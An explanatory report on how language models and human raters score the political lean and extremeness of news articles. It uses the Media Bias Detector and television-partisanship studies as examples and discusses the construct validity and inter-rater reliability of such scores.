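# Scoring the Political Stance and Extremeness of News Articles Automatically: How Reliable the Scores Are and What They Measure

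## What is a political-stance score, and how is one produced?

A political-stance score is a number or category that places one news article on a scale from left to right, or from one party to another. Researchers long relied on human readers to assign these scores, which made it hard to score even a few thousand articles. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and take instructions in ordinary words, can now score hundreds of articles a day. The scores now appear on public websites as well as in research papers.

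*The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a score produced by GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The model scored a *USA Today* report of 2 August 2024 on Kamala Harris securing the Democratic presidential nomination. It gave the article −4 on a scale from −5 (strong support for Democrats) to +5 (strong support for Republicans), and it gave the headline, scored separately, −4 as well. Its written explanation for the article's score cited the emphasis on a historic nomination, the support of prominent Democrats, the record donations, and the criticism of Donald Trump and his allies for racist and misogynistic rhetoric. In a separate step, the model classed the article as news rather than analysis or opinion, so an article can score near the end of the scale without arguing for anyone.

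The same judgement can be expressed on other scales. On a three-way scale, the article would be "left". The public dashboard built on these scores groups the eleven points into five categories. According to the Media Bias Detector's *Methodology*, it shows −4 and −5 as "Democratic", and −1, 0 and +1 as "Neutral". *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), with 50 as neutral. Converting −4 to that scale arithmetically gives 10, but a scorer may not give the article a 10, because one scale has parties at its ends and the other has ideologies.

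### Basic terms

*Extremeness* is the distance between a stance score *s* and the midpoint *m* of its scale, or |*s* − *m*|. A Breitbart report of 1 August 2024, on a court ruling that let Texas keep busing migrants to New York, scored +4 in the same sample. Its stance is opposite to that of the Harris article, but the two are equally extreme. Calling an article extreme in this sense does not imply that its views are extremist.

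An *outlet rating* is a single left-right label for a whole news organisation. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Media News Daily* (2026) advertises ratings of more than 11,000 sources, labelled from left through "least biased" to right. Ad Fontes Media uses human analysts, and *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the firm trains them and selects the content they rate. An outlet rating cannot distinguish between two articles from the same publisher. The day before the Harris report, *USA Today* ran a piece on Paul Whelan, a former Marine whom Russia had just released in a prisoner swap, and GPT-4o scored that article −1.

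*Bias* here means departure from some standard of fair or accurate coverage. A stance score contains no such standard. In *The Media Bias Detector*, the version of their work published in *Science Advances* in September, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) decline to give any article or publisher a bias score, despite their tool's name, because two readers may disagree completely about what a fair article would have said and still agree on which party the actual article favours.

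*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent scorings of the same article agree. Haider and colleagues ran the same prompt five times on 50 articles. The scores from different runs had an average correlation of 0.99 (Pearson's r, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship), and 35 of the 50 articles got the same score every time. Researchers usually measure agreement between human raters with Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which correct for agreement by chance.

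*Validity* is how well a score measures the property it is meant to measure, called the *construct*. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, a program that counted the word "Republican" would return the same number on every run, but it would not distinguish attacks on the party from praise for it. Researchers also differ in which construct they mean by an article's stance.

### The steps from web page to number

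The Media Bias Detector shows each step in some detail. The Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania launched it in June 2024 with ten publishers, including the Associated Press, Fox News, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*. In May 2025 the lab added eleven more, including the BBC, Reuters and Newsmax, bringing the total to 21.

The software first takes a snapshot of each publisher's homepage five times a day, from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. Eastern Time. It ranks the articles by prominence, using their distance from the top of the page, headline size and the size of any images. The lab collects the top 30 and, to save money, labels only the top 20. It excludes videos, podcasts and photo galleries. The scores therefore describe what publishers display prominently, and an article deep inside a site may never get one.

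The software then cleans the text by removing advertisements and stock phrases such as "Listen 5 minutes", which could otherwise influence the score. Haider and colleagues say they cover so few publishers partly because each site's layout needs its own cleaning rules, and writing these for thousands of sites would be unworkable.

The cleaning also removes the outlet's name wherever it appears outside the story itself, because a model given a page with "Breitbart" at the top might score Breitbart's reputation instead of the article. The name stays in when it is part of the story, as when a politician "told Breitbart News" something, so the model may still be able to identify the publisher.

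Researchers must then choose which unit of text to score. The detector scores whole articles and headlines separately, and its prompt for headlines also includes the article's topic as context. The choice affects the result. Across the more than 140,000 articles the lab collected in 2024, headlines leaned more Republican on average than the articles themselves. In political news, articles leaned slightly Democratic, while their headlines scored as effectively neutral. The lab labels single sentences for tone and for which party they mention, but it does not score their stance because such scores did not appear to be reliable.

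Longer texts need a different unit of scoring, such as a segment or a summary. Dutta and colleagues cut television transcripts into segments of about 800 words, or roughly five minutes of speech, which is long enough to keep the context and short enough for the models they used. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, worked with party manifestos, some over 150 pages long. They had the models write a summary of 300 to 400 words on each policy issue and then score it. The results were substantially worse when they skipped the summary.

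The scorer also needs a definition of what it is scoring. Haider and colleagues define "lean" as the extent to which an article aligns, explicitly or implicitly, with the viewpoints, policies or concerns of Republicans versus Democrats. In their prompt, they ask which party the article supports and explain that this can mean support for a party's viewpoints, politicians or policies. They describe three points on the scale (−5, 0 and +5) but not the values in between, so the model has to infer the difference between, say, −2 and −3. Benoit and colleagues used a seven-point scale and described every point for each issue. They also tried nine wordings of their scoring prompt and concluded that small changes were not critical for their task, but they were scoring manifestos, and the finding may not carry over to news.

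The model then writes a short paragraph on how the article supports one party or the other, followed by a whole number from −5 to +5, as the detector's prompt requires. A language model generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before, so the number can draw on an explanation written first, whereas an explanation written afterward could only justify a number already chosen. Haider and colleagues report that this order makes the scores more consistent and gives people something to check. The score can still be wrong even when the explanation is sensible.

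The last step is to aggregate the scores. The detector averages article scores by publisher and by topic, which shows variation that a single rating for each outlet would hide. In 2024, for example, *The New York Times* leaned left on the environment and was close to neutral on technology, while Fox News leaned right on both. Benoit and colleagues also took the mean of the scores from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

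A publisher's average stance score reflects both how it writes and what it writes about. *The Wall Street Journal* had the most neutral average of the ten original publishers, which Haider and colleagues attribute largely to its heavy coverage of business, a subject with little partisan content. Averaging also lets left and right scores cancel. A publisher with one article at −4 and another at +4 has a mean stance of 0, the same as a publisher whose articles all score 0. Measuring extremeness requires taking each article's distance from the midpoint before averaging, which gives 4 for the first publisher and 0 for the second. Dutta and colleagues do it in this order for television segments. Averaging many articles reduces random error, but not systematic error that shifts every score in the same direction.

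### Three families of method

The steps above are for scoring with a language model. Researchers have also used other kinds of scorers, and the kinds differ mainly in what they learn from.

The oldest of the three families is based on how politicians speak. In a 2010 study of American daily newspapers, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared the papers' language with that of Democratic and Republican members of Congress. If one party tends to say "death tax" and the other "estate tax", a newspaper's preference between the two phrases is weak evidence of its political position, and many such phrases are combined to estimate that position. The method doesn't require anyone to read and label news articles, but it does require journalists to reveal their leanings through the same words as politicians.

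Dutta and colleagues tested that assumption on television. They trained a statistical model on the two-word phrases in legislators' floor speeches to predict the legislators' ideological positions, as estimated from their votes. On congressional speech, the model's predictions correlated with those positions at 0.85. On 250 television segments that research assistants had scored, the correlation was 0.225. A later technique, which measures how easily a neutral listener could guess a speaker's party from the choice of words, reached 0.819 on the same segments, so counting words can work on television, but the vocabulary learned in Congress transferred poorly.

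To build a trained classifier, developers collect articles or sentences that already carry a label, adjust a model until its output matches those labels as closely as possible, and then run it on new text. *To Bias or Not to Bias* (2025) describes a typical case, a neural network fine-tuned (trained further) on a dataset in which experts had marked biased sentences. That classifier detects slanted wording but not whether it leans left or right, because its labels didn't record political direction. A stance classifier needs stance labels, and since human judgements are expensive, developers may be tempted to give every article its outlet's rating.

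Prompted language models are the newest family. They have already learned from enormous amounts of general text what American parties stand for and how partisans write, so a user can describe the task in words and supply no labelled articles. This is called "zero-shot" prompting, and the Media Bias Detector uses it throughout. Benoit and colleagues instead use "few-shot" prompting, in which the prompt includes a few sample summaries with expert scores. A user can also fine-tune a language model on labelled articles, which leaves little difference between this family and trained classifiers. Fine-tuning is easiest with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

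GPT-4o is convenient, but no one outside OpenAI can examine the text from which it learned what a Republican viewpoint is, whereas a researcher can list the phrases behind a vocabulary score and inspect the labels behind a classifier. OpenAI can also withdraw the model. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that having to switch to a successor would affect the consistency of their data and might require them to rescore old articles.

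### When the corpus is too large for a language model

Scoring hundreds of articles a day with a model like GPT-4o is affordable, but Dutta and colleagues had 408,464 television episodes, divided into 3,505,401 segments. Scoring them all with GPT-4o would have been prohibitively expensive, so they combined two of the families. GPT-4o scored 86,131 segments, about 2.5 per cent of the total. They then converted each segment into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its content, and trained a small neural network to predict GPT-4o's score from those numbers. The network scored the remaining 3.4 million segments at a fraction of the cost.

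On episodes held back from training, the scores that the small model (the "student") gave to single segments correlated with those of GPT-4o (the "teacher") at 0.90. For whole episodes, each scored as the average of its segments, the correlation was 0.98, because the errors on individual segments partly cancelled. The student is trained only on the teacher's scores, not on human judgements, so if GPT-4o scores some topic as more partisan than people do, the student learns to do the same. A high correlation therefore shows only that the student reproduces the teacher's scores closely, and the scores themselves have to be validated against human judgement.

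### Who uses the scores

Researchers are the most obvious users. In October 2026 Penn MEDIATED's *New Tools to Audit LLMs and Study the Media*, a newsletter from a University of Pennsylvania centre, announced the release of the detector's scored articles and code for others to use in their own research. The lab also intended the tool for a wider public from the start. At the launch its founder, Duncan Watts, told Scheffler (2024) that the aim was to quantify how publishers cover topics and events, not to judge which publisher is more biased. Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Media Bias Detector*, tested the tool with 13 experts from journalism, communications and political science, then surveyed 150 news consumers.

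Commercial use still relies heavily on outlet ratings. The news application Ground News attaches them to publishers, and Ad Fontes Media's *Static Media Bias Chart* page offers services to advertisers, publishers, educators and individuals. Ad Fontes Media's *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (2024) reports that news organisations have asked the firm to audit their content for political bias or factual shortcomings. The *Los Angeles Times* has put AI-generated viewpoint labels on its own opinion articles.

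## What could a score for an article be measuring?

Suppose an American newspaper reports that consumer prices rose 6 per cent over the past year, up from 4 per cent the year before. The president is a Democrat. The reporter gives the official figures correctly, notes that the president had promised to bring prices down, and quotes an economist who blames federal spending. She does not mention that wages and employment also rose, and she offers no opinion of her own.

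Before placing this invented report on a left-right scale, a researcher has to choose a construct, meaning what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers have used at least six constructs, and each can produce a different score. The scores in the table are also invented, and they use the Media Bias Detector's scale from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican).

| Construct | What the scorer judges | Score | Reason |
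|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a party's positions | Which party's views and policies the text supports | +2 | The only explanation for the price rise is one that Republicans favour |
| The author's own stance | What the writer argues for | 0 | The reporter argues for nothing |
| Tone toward each party | How favourably the text portrays Democrats and, separately, Republicans | +1.25 | Slightly unfavourable to Democrats, neutral toward Republicans |
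| The topic's association with a party | Which party benefits from attention to the subject | +3 | High inflation embarrasses the party in power |
| Departure from fair coverage | How far the text falls short of a stated standard | 0 or +2 | 0 if accurate figures are enough, +2 if a fair report must mention wages and jobs |
| The audience's politics | Who clicks on the article or shares it | −3 or +3 | The answer depends on who reads the newspaper |

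### Position, stance and topic

A writer's stance and the politics of the policy under discussion can be opposed. Sinno, Oviedo and colleagues (2021), in *Political Ideology and Polarization*, give an example from *The Federalist*, a conservative online magazine. Its writer complained in 2019 that Republicans and Joe Biden were attacking government-run health care only for its cost, as if it would be good if the country could afford it. The policy is liberal but the writer's stance is conservative, so a scorer who goes by the policy will place the article on the left, and one who goes by the argument will place it on the right.

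Sinno and colleagues labelled the policy. Their annotators read 721 paragraphs from 175 news articles about the US federal budget, published between 1947 and the mid-1970s, and rated each paragraph separately on economic, social and foreign policy. In 78.3 per cent of the articles, at least two of these labels differed, counting neutral as different from liberal or conservative. Anyone who gives a whole article one score therefore has to decide how to combine its parts, and few scoring instructions include a rule for doing so.

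Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, asked raters to make one overall judgement of each article that combined its use of partisan vocabulary, its political position (such as opposition to abortion) and its coverage of issues that matter to one party's voters. The raters scored 3,759 American articles from 2019 on a seven-point scale, and the researchers used most of those scores to fine-tune Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google.

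The researchers illustrated issue coverage with an official forecast that a minimum-wage bill would lift 1 million people out of poverty and eliminate 1.5 million jobs. An article that reported only the job losses would lean right, and one that reported only the fall in poverty would lean left. By the same reasoning, the inflation report leans right because it leaves out wages and employment. Someone making an overall judgement can consider all of these things, but readers can't tell from the resulting number which of them mattered. Two raters may both choose "somewhat right-wing", one because of the wording and the other because of an omission.

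### Why the Media Bias Detector measures lean

Braghieri and colleagues used the word "bias" in their instructions to raters but call the quantity slant in the paper. Haider and colleagues decline to score bias. They argue that readers often call an article biased because they disagree with it, treating their own opinions as the truth. On contentious issues there is no agreed truth to measure bias against. Readers may call even a neutral article biased if they think that the facts favoured one side and that the journalist should have said so.

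Their second reason is that selection and framing are hard to separate. In their example, also about inflation, a journalist emphasises high prices and omits high employment and rising wages. One critic could say that the journalist framed the economy negatively, and another that the journalist selected the negative facts. Haider and colleagues therefore measure properties that are easier to judge, such as topic, tone and lean, and look for differences between publishers and over time.

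They acknowledge that, because of this choice, their scores cannot detect false balance within an article, where a journalist presents two unequal claims as equals. They suggest that researchers could make firmer claims of bias where an objective record exists, as it does for economic indicators. For instance, a researcher could check whether a newspaper gives a 6 per cent inflation rate the same prominence under presidents of either party. That comparison needs many articles, so it could not show whether a single report on inflation was fair.

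Lean is still defined broadly, as explicit or implicit alignment with a party's "viewpoints, policies, or concerns", and almost any subject can be a party's concern. Haider and colleagues report that GPT-4o tends to place articles supporting social justice movements on the Democratic side even when the writer neither endorses nor criticises a party. A Fox News sports story in which the beach volleyball player Kerri Walsh Jennings described her pride in representing the United States at the Olympics scored +3, only one point below the Breitbart report on busing migrants. The model's explanation linked patriotism with Republican viewpoints and mentioned Fox's conservative reputation.

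One objection to implicit alignment is that it counts an article's topic as a stance. Suppose a newspaper covers climate change every day in even-handed articles. If the model treats climate as a Democratic concern, the newspaper's average score will move left, and readers can't tell from the average alone whether its reporters favour Democrats or its editors think climate change is important.

Haider and colleagues accept that lean is multidimensional and somewhat subjective. They do not try to draw a firm line between what an outlet covers and how it covers it, because they argue that publishers influence readers partly through their choice of subject. They also label each article's topic separately, so users can compare publishers on the same topic. This approach works well for comparing publishers. If two newspapers both cover immigration and one scores three points further right, the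 shared topic is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The approach does not help a reader with a single article, because nobody can tell how much of the volleyball story's +3 came from its subject. One of the students who reviewed the scores similarly complained that some articles unrelated to politics had received a non-zero lean.

Braghieri and colleagues avoid part of the problem by removing articles on sport, entertainment and weather before scoring, because they consider slant poorly defined for those topics. Their filter would exclude the volleyball story but keep the climate articles.

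### Rating each party separately

Tone toward the parties is a narrower construct, which Budak, Goel and Rao measured in *Fair and Balanced?* (2016). They recruited 749 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge 10,502 political articles that fifteen news outlets and blogs published in 2013. The raters answered two separate questions, one about the article's tone toward Democrats and one about its tone toward Republicans, each on a five-point scale from "very positive" to "very negative".

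The researchers then combined the answers. Let *D* be the article's favourability toward Democrats and *R* its favourability toward Republicans, each running from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive) in steps of 0.5. Their score is equivalent to:

score = (*R* − *D*) / 2

The inflation report is somewhat negative toward Democrats (*D* = −0.5) and neutral toward Republicans (*R* = 0), so it scores +0.25. Multiplying by five to match the detector's scale gives the +1.25 in the table.

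The subtraction discards the overall level of praise or criticism. An article scores 0 if it harshly criticizes both parties, praises both, or is neutral toward both. An article could score +0.5 by fiercely attacking Democrats without praising or criticizing Republicans, or by warmly praising Republicans without praising or criticizing Democrats.

The lost information matters because Budak and colleagues found that every outlet except Daily Kos and Breitbart, the two political blogs in the sample, portrayed both parties negatively on average. Right-leaning outlets treated Republicans about as centrist outlets did but criticised Democrats more, and left-leaning outlets did the reverse. The mainstream outlets furthest apart, *The New York Times* (−0.05) and Fox News (+0.11), differed by only 0.16 on a scale two points long. The researchers concluded that major outlets are more alike than people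 generally believe, and attributed this partly to the habit of criticising opponents instead of praising allies. That habit limits the scores, because an article that praises neither party cannot score beyond −0.5 or +0.5, however harshly it treats one of them.

Tone also depends on events. Reports on Democratic scandals scored to the right in both *The New York Times* and Fox News, since it is hard to describe such a scandal in a way that flatters Democrats. Budak and colleagues also acknowledge that a writer can take a liberal or conservative position without favouring a party. An editorial calling for stricter gun laws could score 0 if it mentioned no politician or party.

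### Eight features behind one number

Dutta and colleagues studied how GPT-4o scored the partisanship of television segments from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative). They read its explanations for the scores and identified eight recurring features. Six are the same three features for each party: negative sentiment toward its viewpoints, reinforcement of its viewpoints, and blame directed at it. The other two are inflammatory language and a focus on fact-based reporting. GPT-4o then marked each feature as present or absent, and the researchers used a linear regression to estimate how many points each one added to or subtracted from the score.

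| Feature present in the segment | Directed at Democrats | Directed at Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement of viewpoints | −10.4 | +17.1 |
| Negative sentiment | +8.6 | −8.2 |
| Blame | +6.8 | −9.1 |

A segment with none of the features has a predicted score of 50.4. Inflammatory language adds 1.2 points, and fact-based reporting makes almost no difference. The eight features explained 73 per cent of the variance in the scores on segments not used in the fitting. The small neural network trained to predict GPT-4o's scores explained 80 per cent, using 3,072 numbers per segment.

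Based on the coefficients, different kinds of coverage can get almost the same score. A segment that criticises Democrats and blames them for a problem has a predicted score of about 66, and one that only reinforces Republican viewpoints has a predicted score of about 68, even though a viewer would notice the difference between an attack and an endorsement.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that partisanship is a configuration of rhetorical strategies rather than a single dimension, but the 73 per cent figure does not establish this. Eight short tests may predict a pupil's total mark in mathematics, but we still wouldn't know whether they measure eight abilities or one. Six of the features are also defined partly by political direction, so they should predict a left-right score whether partisanship has one dimension or several.

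Better evidence comes from how the features combine. Fox News reinforced Republican viewpoints in 69.8 per cent of its segments and expressed negative sentiment toward Democratic ones in 61.6 per cent. MSNBC attacked more than it praised, expressing negative sentiment toward Republican viewpoints in 52.5 per cent of segments and reinforcing Democratic ones in 39.3 per cent. Attack and praise also went together more on Fox, where the odds of finding one were 12.6 times higher when the other was present, compared with 4.2 times on MSNBC. A single scale therefore hides a difference between the stations, though it probably loses less information about Fox, where the two strategies so often appear together.

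The method is partly circular because GPT-4o supplied the scores, the explanations that suggested the features, and the feature labels. The researchers re-estimated the regression with the help of 250 segments that people had labelled, and all six party-related features kept their direction and statistical significance. The associations are therefore unlikely to be merely a quirk of the model. This check doesn't show that people starting from the transcripts would have come up with the same eight features.

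Inflammatory language was a weak predictor in this regression, which predicts direction. Either side can use such language in attacks, so its effects largely cancel. It could still strongly predict distance from the midpoint, which the regression did not test.

### The same text with different readers

All the measures above are content-based, since the scorer works from the text. Audience-based measures use the politics of the people who read or share an article. One common version, the favourability score, counts an article's clicks from conservatives (*C*) and liberals (*L*):

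favourability = (*C* − *L*) / (*C* + *L*)

An article with 300 conservative clicks and 100 liberal ones scores +0.5, whatever its writer said.

Wire stories, which a news agency writes and many outlets publish, let us compare scores for the same text with different readers. Braghieri and colleagues found an Associated Press story that four outlets published word for word under slightly different headlines. Their content-based model scored it 0 every time. Its favourability score among Facebook users was −0.53 at Business Insider, −0.50 at NBC News, −0.09 at ABC News and +0.55 at the *New York Post*. The inflation report's score could cross the midpoint in the same way if outlets with different readers published it.

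The same mismatch appeared among widely clicked articles that the model had scored as 0. Their favourability scores clustered toward the two ends of the scale and correlated at 0.85 with a measure of the politics of each outlet's audience. An audience-based score for an article can therefore largely reflect the politics of its publisher's readers. It can also make a partisan article look moderate, as it did for a clearly conservative piece about socialism in Venezuela that the columnist Bret Stephens, himself a conservative, wrote for *The New York Times*.

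Audience-based scores are useful for showing whether liberals and conservatives read the same things, but they are a poor guide to how far apart the texts are. Budak and colleagues point out that even small differences in content could divide audiences sharply along party lines, so these methods can rank outlets but cannot measure the absolute distance between them.

### What "centre" can mean

The midpoint of a scale is as ambiguous as its ends. An article may score 0 because it is:

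- neutral, with no support for either side;
- balanced, with material favourable to both sides;
- moderate, with a position between those of the parties;
- not political at all.

A column arguing for a compromise on immigration is moderate but not neutral, because it advocates a policy. It may also be unbalanced if the writer dismisses both parties' arguments.

GPT-4o's scores for the Media Bias Detector mix several of these meanings. The model gave 0 to an Associated Press story about a Turkish Olympic shooter, which is not political. It also gave 0 to an Associated Press analysis of Israeli strikes in Beirut and Tehran, which is political but takes no side between Democrats and Republicans. The dashboard's "Neutral" category would include both, along with the article on Paul Whelan, which the model described as balanced between the Trump and Biden administrations.

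Sinno and colleagues separate some of the meanings. Their annotators could, for example, mark a paragraph "irrelevant" to economic policy and keep "neutral" for paragraphs about the economy. But "neutral" still covered both paragraphs with no ideology and paragraphs that mixed liberal and conservative elements. In one mixed paragraph, a senator argued for expanding consumption and the Treasury Secretary replied in favour of production.

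Dutta and colleagues told GPT-4o that a score of 50 meant "Neutral / non-partisan", so a weather forecast and an even-handed debate can both receive it. They found that the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC stayed close to 50, partly because roughly three-quarters of their airtime went to crime and to subjects outside the study's main political topics, such as weather and sport. But these networks were also less partisan than the cable stations on every topic.

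A score near the centre does not show that an article is fair, however the centre is defined. Braghieri and colleagues define "moderate" articles as those that raters placed near the middle, and say they do not treat these articles as unbiased or as a standard of objectivity. Moderate articles can contain serious errors, and accurate reporting can help a party when its claims are true.

### Using an American scale in other countries

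The Media Bias Detector also scores articles from British publishers, but it instructs the model to rate their lean "within the U.S. political context". In August 2024 Remona Aly wrote in *The Guardian* about the fear that far-right riots had caused among minorities in Britain and the solidarity that followed. GPT-4o scored her column −5, the strongest possible support for Democrats, because she condemned racism and Islamophobia and the model associated diversity and inclusion with that party. The score fits the definition of lean, but it doesn't show where the column stands relative to any British party.

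Other designs depend on American politics in less obvious ways. Braghieri and colleagues gave their raters politicians as reference points, from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez at 1 through Chuck Schumer at 3 and Mitt Romney at 5 to Ted Cruz at 7. They also left foreign outlets out of their sample. The subtraction that Budak and colleagues used needs exactly two parties. In a country with five, raters could judge an article's tone toward each party, but researchers would need another rule to combine the five ratings into one number.

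A left-right scale also relies on the assumption that opinions on different issues go together in familiar combinations. A party that wants more welfare spending and less immigration could score near the middle of a single scale, beside a centrist party that wants neither. The problem arises even within the United States. Sinno and colleagues started with economic and social dimensions, then added a foreign dimension after a pilot because tariffs and import quotas did not fit the first two.

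Dutta and colleagues studied only American stations and left other countries for future work. None of these studies applied an American scale to another country's news and compared the scores with the judgements of raters from that country. Until someone does, it is safest to read a foreign article's score on such a scale as a measure of how closely its concerns resemble those of American parties.

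## How far do people agree when they rate the same articles?

Researchers usually test automated stance scores by comparing them with people's scores for the same articles. If those people disagree, it is unclear what the automated scores should match. Published figures for human agreement range from nearly perfect to little better than chance. They vary partly because raters differ in skill, and partly because researchers report different statistics and choose different articles.

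### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of articles that two raters label the same way. Suppose two raters label the same 100 articles, and each rates 80 as centre, 10 as left and 10 as right. The table shows one way their labels could match up.

| | Second rater: left | Second rater: centre | Second rater: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: left** | 4 | 6 | 0 |
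| **First rater: centre** | 6 | 67 | 7 |
| **First rater: right** | 0 | 7 | 3 |

They agree on 4 + 67 + 3 = 74 articles, so their raw agreement is 74 per cent. But two people who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would both choose "centre" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of articles, "left" for 1 per cent and "right" for another 1 per cent, so chance agreement is 66 per cent.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the raters covered. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the chance agreement, then:

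kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

For these raters, kappa is (0.74 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.24. If each rater had used the three labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 33 per cent, and the same observed agreement of 74 per cent would have given a kappa of about 0.61.

The low value reflects real disagreement. Each rater judged that 20 articles leaned to one side, but they gave the same leaning label to only 7. Nearly all their agreement came from articles that both called centre. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the same pattern in real data. In four studies where fewer than 14 per cent of the labels were positive, coders agreed on more than 85 per cent of texts, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was below 0.45. Such low values are also unstable, since changing one label in a sample of 100 texts can shift alpha considerably.

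Plain kappa counts a disagreement between left and centre the same as one between left and right. *Weighted* kappa penalises disagreements more the further apart the two labels are. One common choice of penalty is the square of the distance, which gives 1 for labels one step apart and 4 for labels two steps apart. The raters in the example have an average penalty of 0.26, against 0.40 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.26/0.40 = 0.35. This is higher than plain kappa because the raters never put the same article on opposite sides.

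Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the articles. It works with any number of raters. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) explains the choice of alpha for groups of ten workers using an ordered scale. Cohen's kappa compares only two raters at a time, and Fleiss' kappa, which extends it to larger groups, treats the labels as unordered categories. Alpha depends on how the researcher measures the distance between ratings. In the example, it is 0.24 if left, centre and right are unordered categories, and 0.35 if they are evenly spaced points on a scale.

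Some researchers calculate chance agreement from the number of labels alone, ignoring how often raters used each one. The resulting "free-marginal" kappa for the two raters would be 0.61, despite their heavy use of "centre". *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) reports a free-marginal kappa of 0.458 among five people judging whether single facts were biased, and a Cohen's kappa of 0.347 when one of them tried to predict the majority judgment of the other four. The two figures also come from different comparisons, so the choice of formula doesn't explain the whole gap.

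### What studies have found

In Dutta and colleagues' television study, three trained research assistants independently rated 250 segments on an 11-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) compared trained and untrained raters on the same 60 news items, each a headline with a summary or opening paragraph. Two trained researchers labelled every item left, centre or right. In August 2024, 124 people recruited through Mechanical Turk labelled three items each, which gave about six ratings per item.

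Three other studies asked somewhat different questions. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) had three researchers sort news texts about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict into seven categories, according to which side, if any, the text was biased against. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, recruited 354 Americans through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant read six news articles and rated, using a supplied definition, how strongly they agreed that each one contained political bias. Yeh, Loni and colleagues (2019), in *DpgMedia2019*, asked subscribers to Dutch newspapers to rate how biased articles in the previous day's paper were, meaning how far each article was for or against a person or group.

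| Study | Raters | Texts | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | 3 trained assistants | 250 television segments | Left to right, 11 points | Weighted kappa 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 trained researchers | 60 short news items | Left, centre, right | Kappa 0.87, alpha 0.93 |
| Wang and colleagues | 124 crowd workers | The same 60 items | Left, centre, right | Average alpha 0.18 |
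| *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* | 3 researchers | News texts on one conflict | 7 categories | Kappa 0.65 to 0.68 |
| Wessel and colleagues | 354 crowd workers | 300 news articles | Strength, 6 points | Alpha 0.56 |
| Yeh and colleagues | Newspaper subscribers | 766 Dutch articles | Strength, 5 points | Alpha 0.18 |

The last two rows measure only how strong the bias is, so even a perfect score there would give no information about whether it favours the left or the right.

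The Dutch figure, if anything, overstates agreement. Alpha was 0.142 across all the ratings. It rose to only 0.18 after Yeh and colleagues removed uninterested and unreliable raters, along with articles that had fewer than three ratings or that many people found impossible to judge. They chose the cut-off for unreliable raters partly by looking at the alpha it would produce. They attribute the low figure partly to their brief instructions, since they had added their questions to an existing survey and didn't want to burden people with a long explanation.

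In the study by Wang and colleagues, the crowd workers' average agreement of 0.18 was measured before anyone saw a language model's output. Agreement varied greatly by news topic, from −0.15 for stories about Hungary taking over the presidency of the EU Council to a perfect 1 for stories about a UN court ruling on Israeli settlements. A negative value means that people agreed less than chance would predict. Each topic had only three articles, so the values for single topics are unreliable, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the crowd workers' average of 0.18 and the researchers' 0.93.

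### Raters and their task

That comparison is the best evidence in the table that agreement depends on who the raters are, because both groups labelled the same items. But the groups differed in more than training. The crowd workers had at most 15 minutes for the whole study, and nobody told them that their three articles came from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning publisher.

Older work on biased language shows a similar pattern. *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection* reports an alpha of 0.144 for labels from crowd workers and 0.419 for labels from trained experts. Experience may matter even among researchers. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three annotators marking biased words reached an alpha of 0.47, and the two most experienced reached 0.61. With only three people, though, one pair will almost always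 agree more than the others, even if experience makes no difference.

Agreement can depend as much on which people work together as on their instructions. Annotators for *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) searched political texts for enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. They all followed the same guidelines, but alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, mainly because different people annotated different batches. A kappa of 0.87 from one pair of researchers therefore doesn't guarantee that another pair would agree as closely.

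People with similar backgrounds may also agree because they share assumptions. *MBIC* (2021) is a set of sentences that crowd workers labelled as biased or impartial. Agreement was low overall (Fleiss' kappa of 0.21) but higher among workers with similar politics. Three assistants in one laboratory could agree closely about where the centre lies and still all place it too far left or right.

The number of categories has a less predictable effect. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) had two experts rate answers written by AI systems. Their alpha was 0.72 when they judged whether an answer was neutral and 0.65 when they chose among three political leanings, just below the study's minimum of 0.67. The paper attributes the drop to the extra category. But the experts judged leaning only for answers that had failed the neutrality test, so the two figures come from different samples, and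 the gap between them is small.

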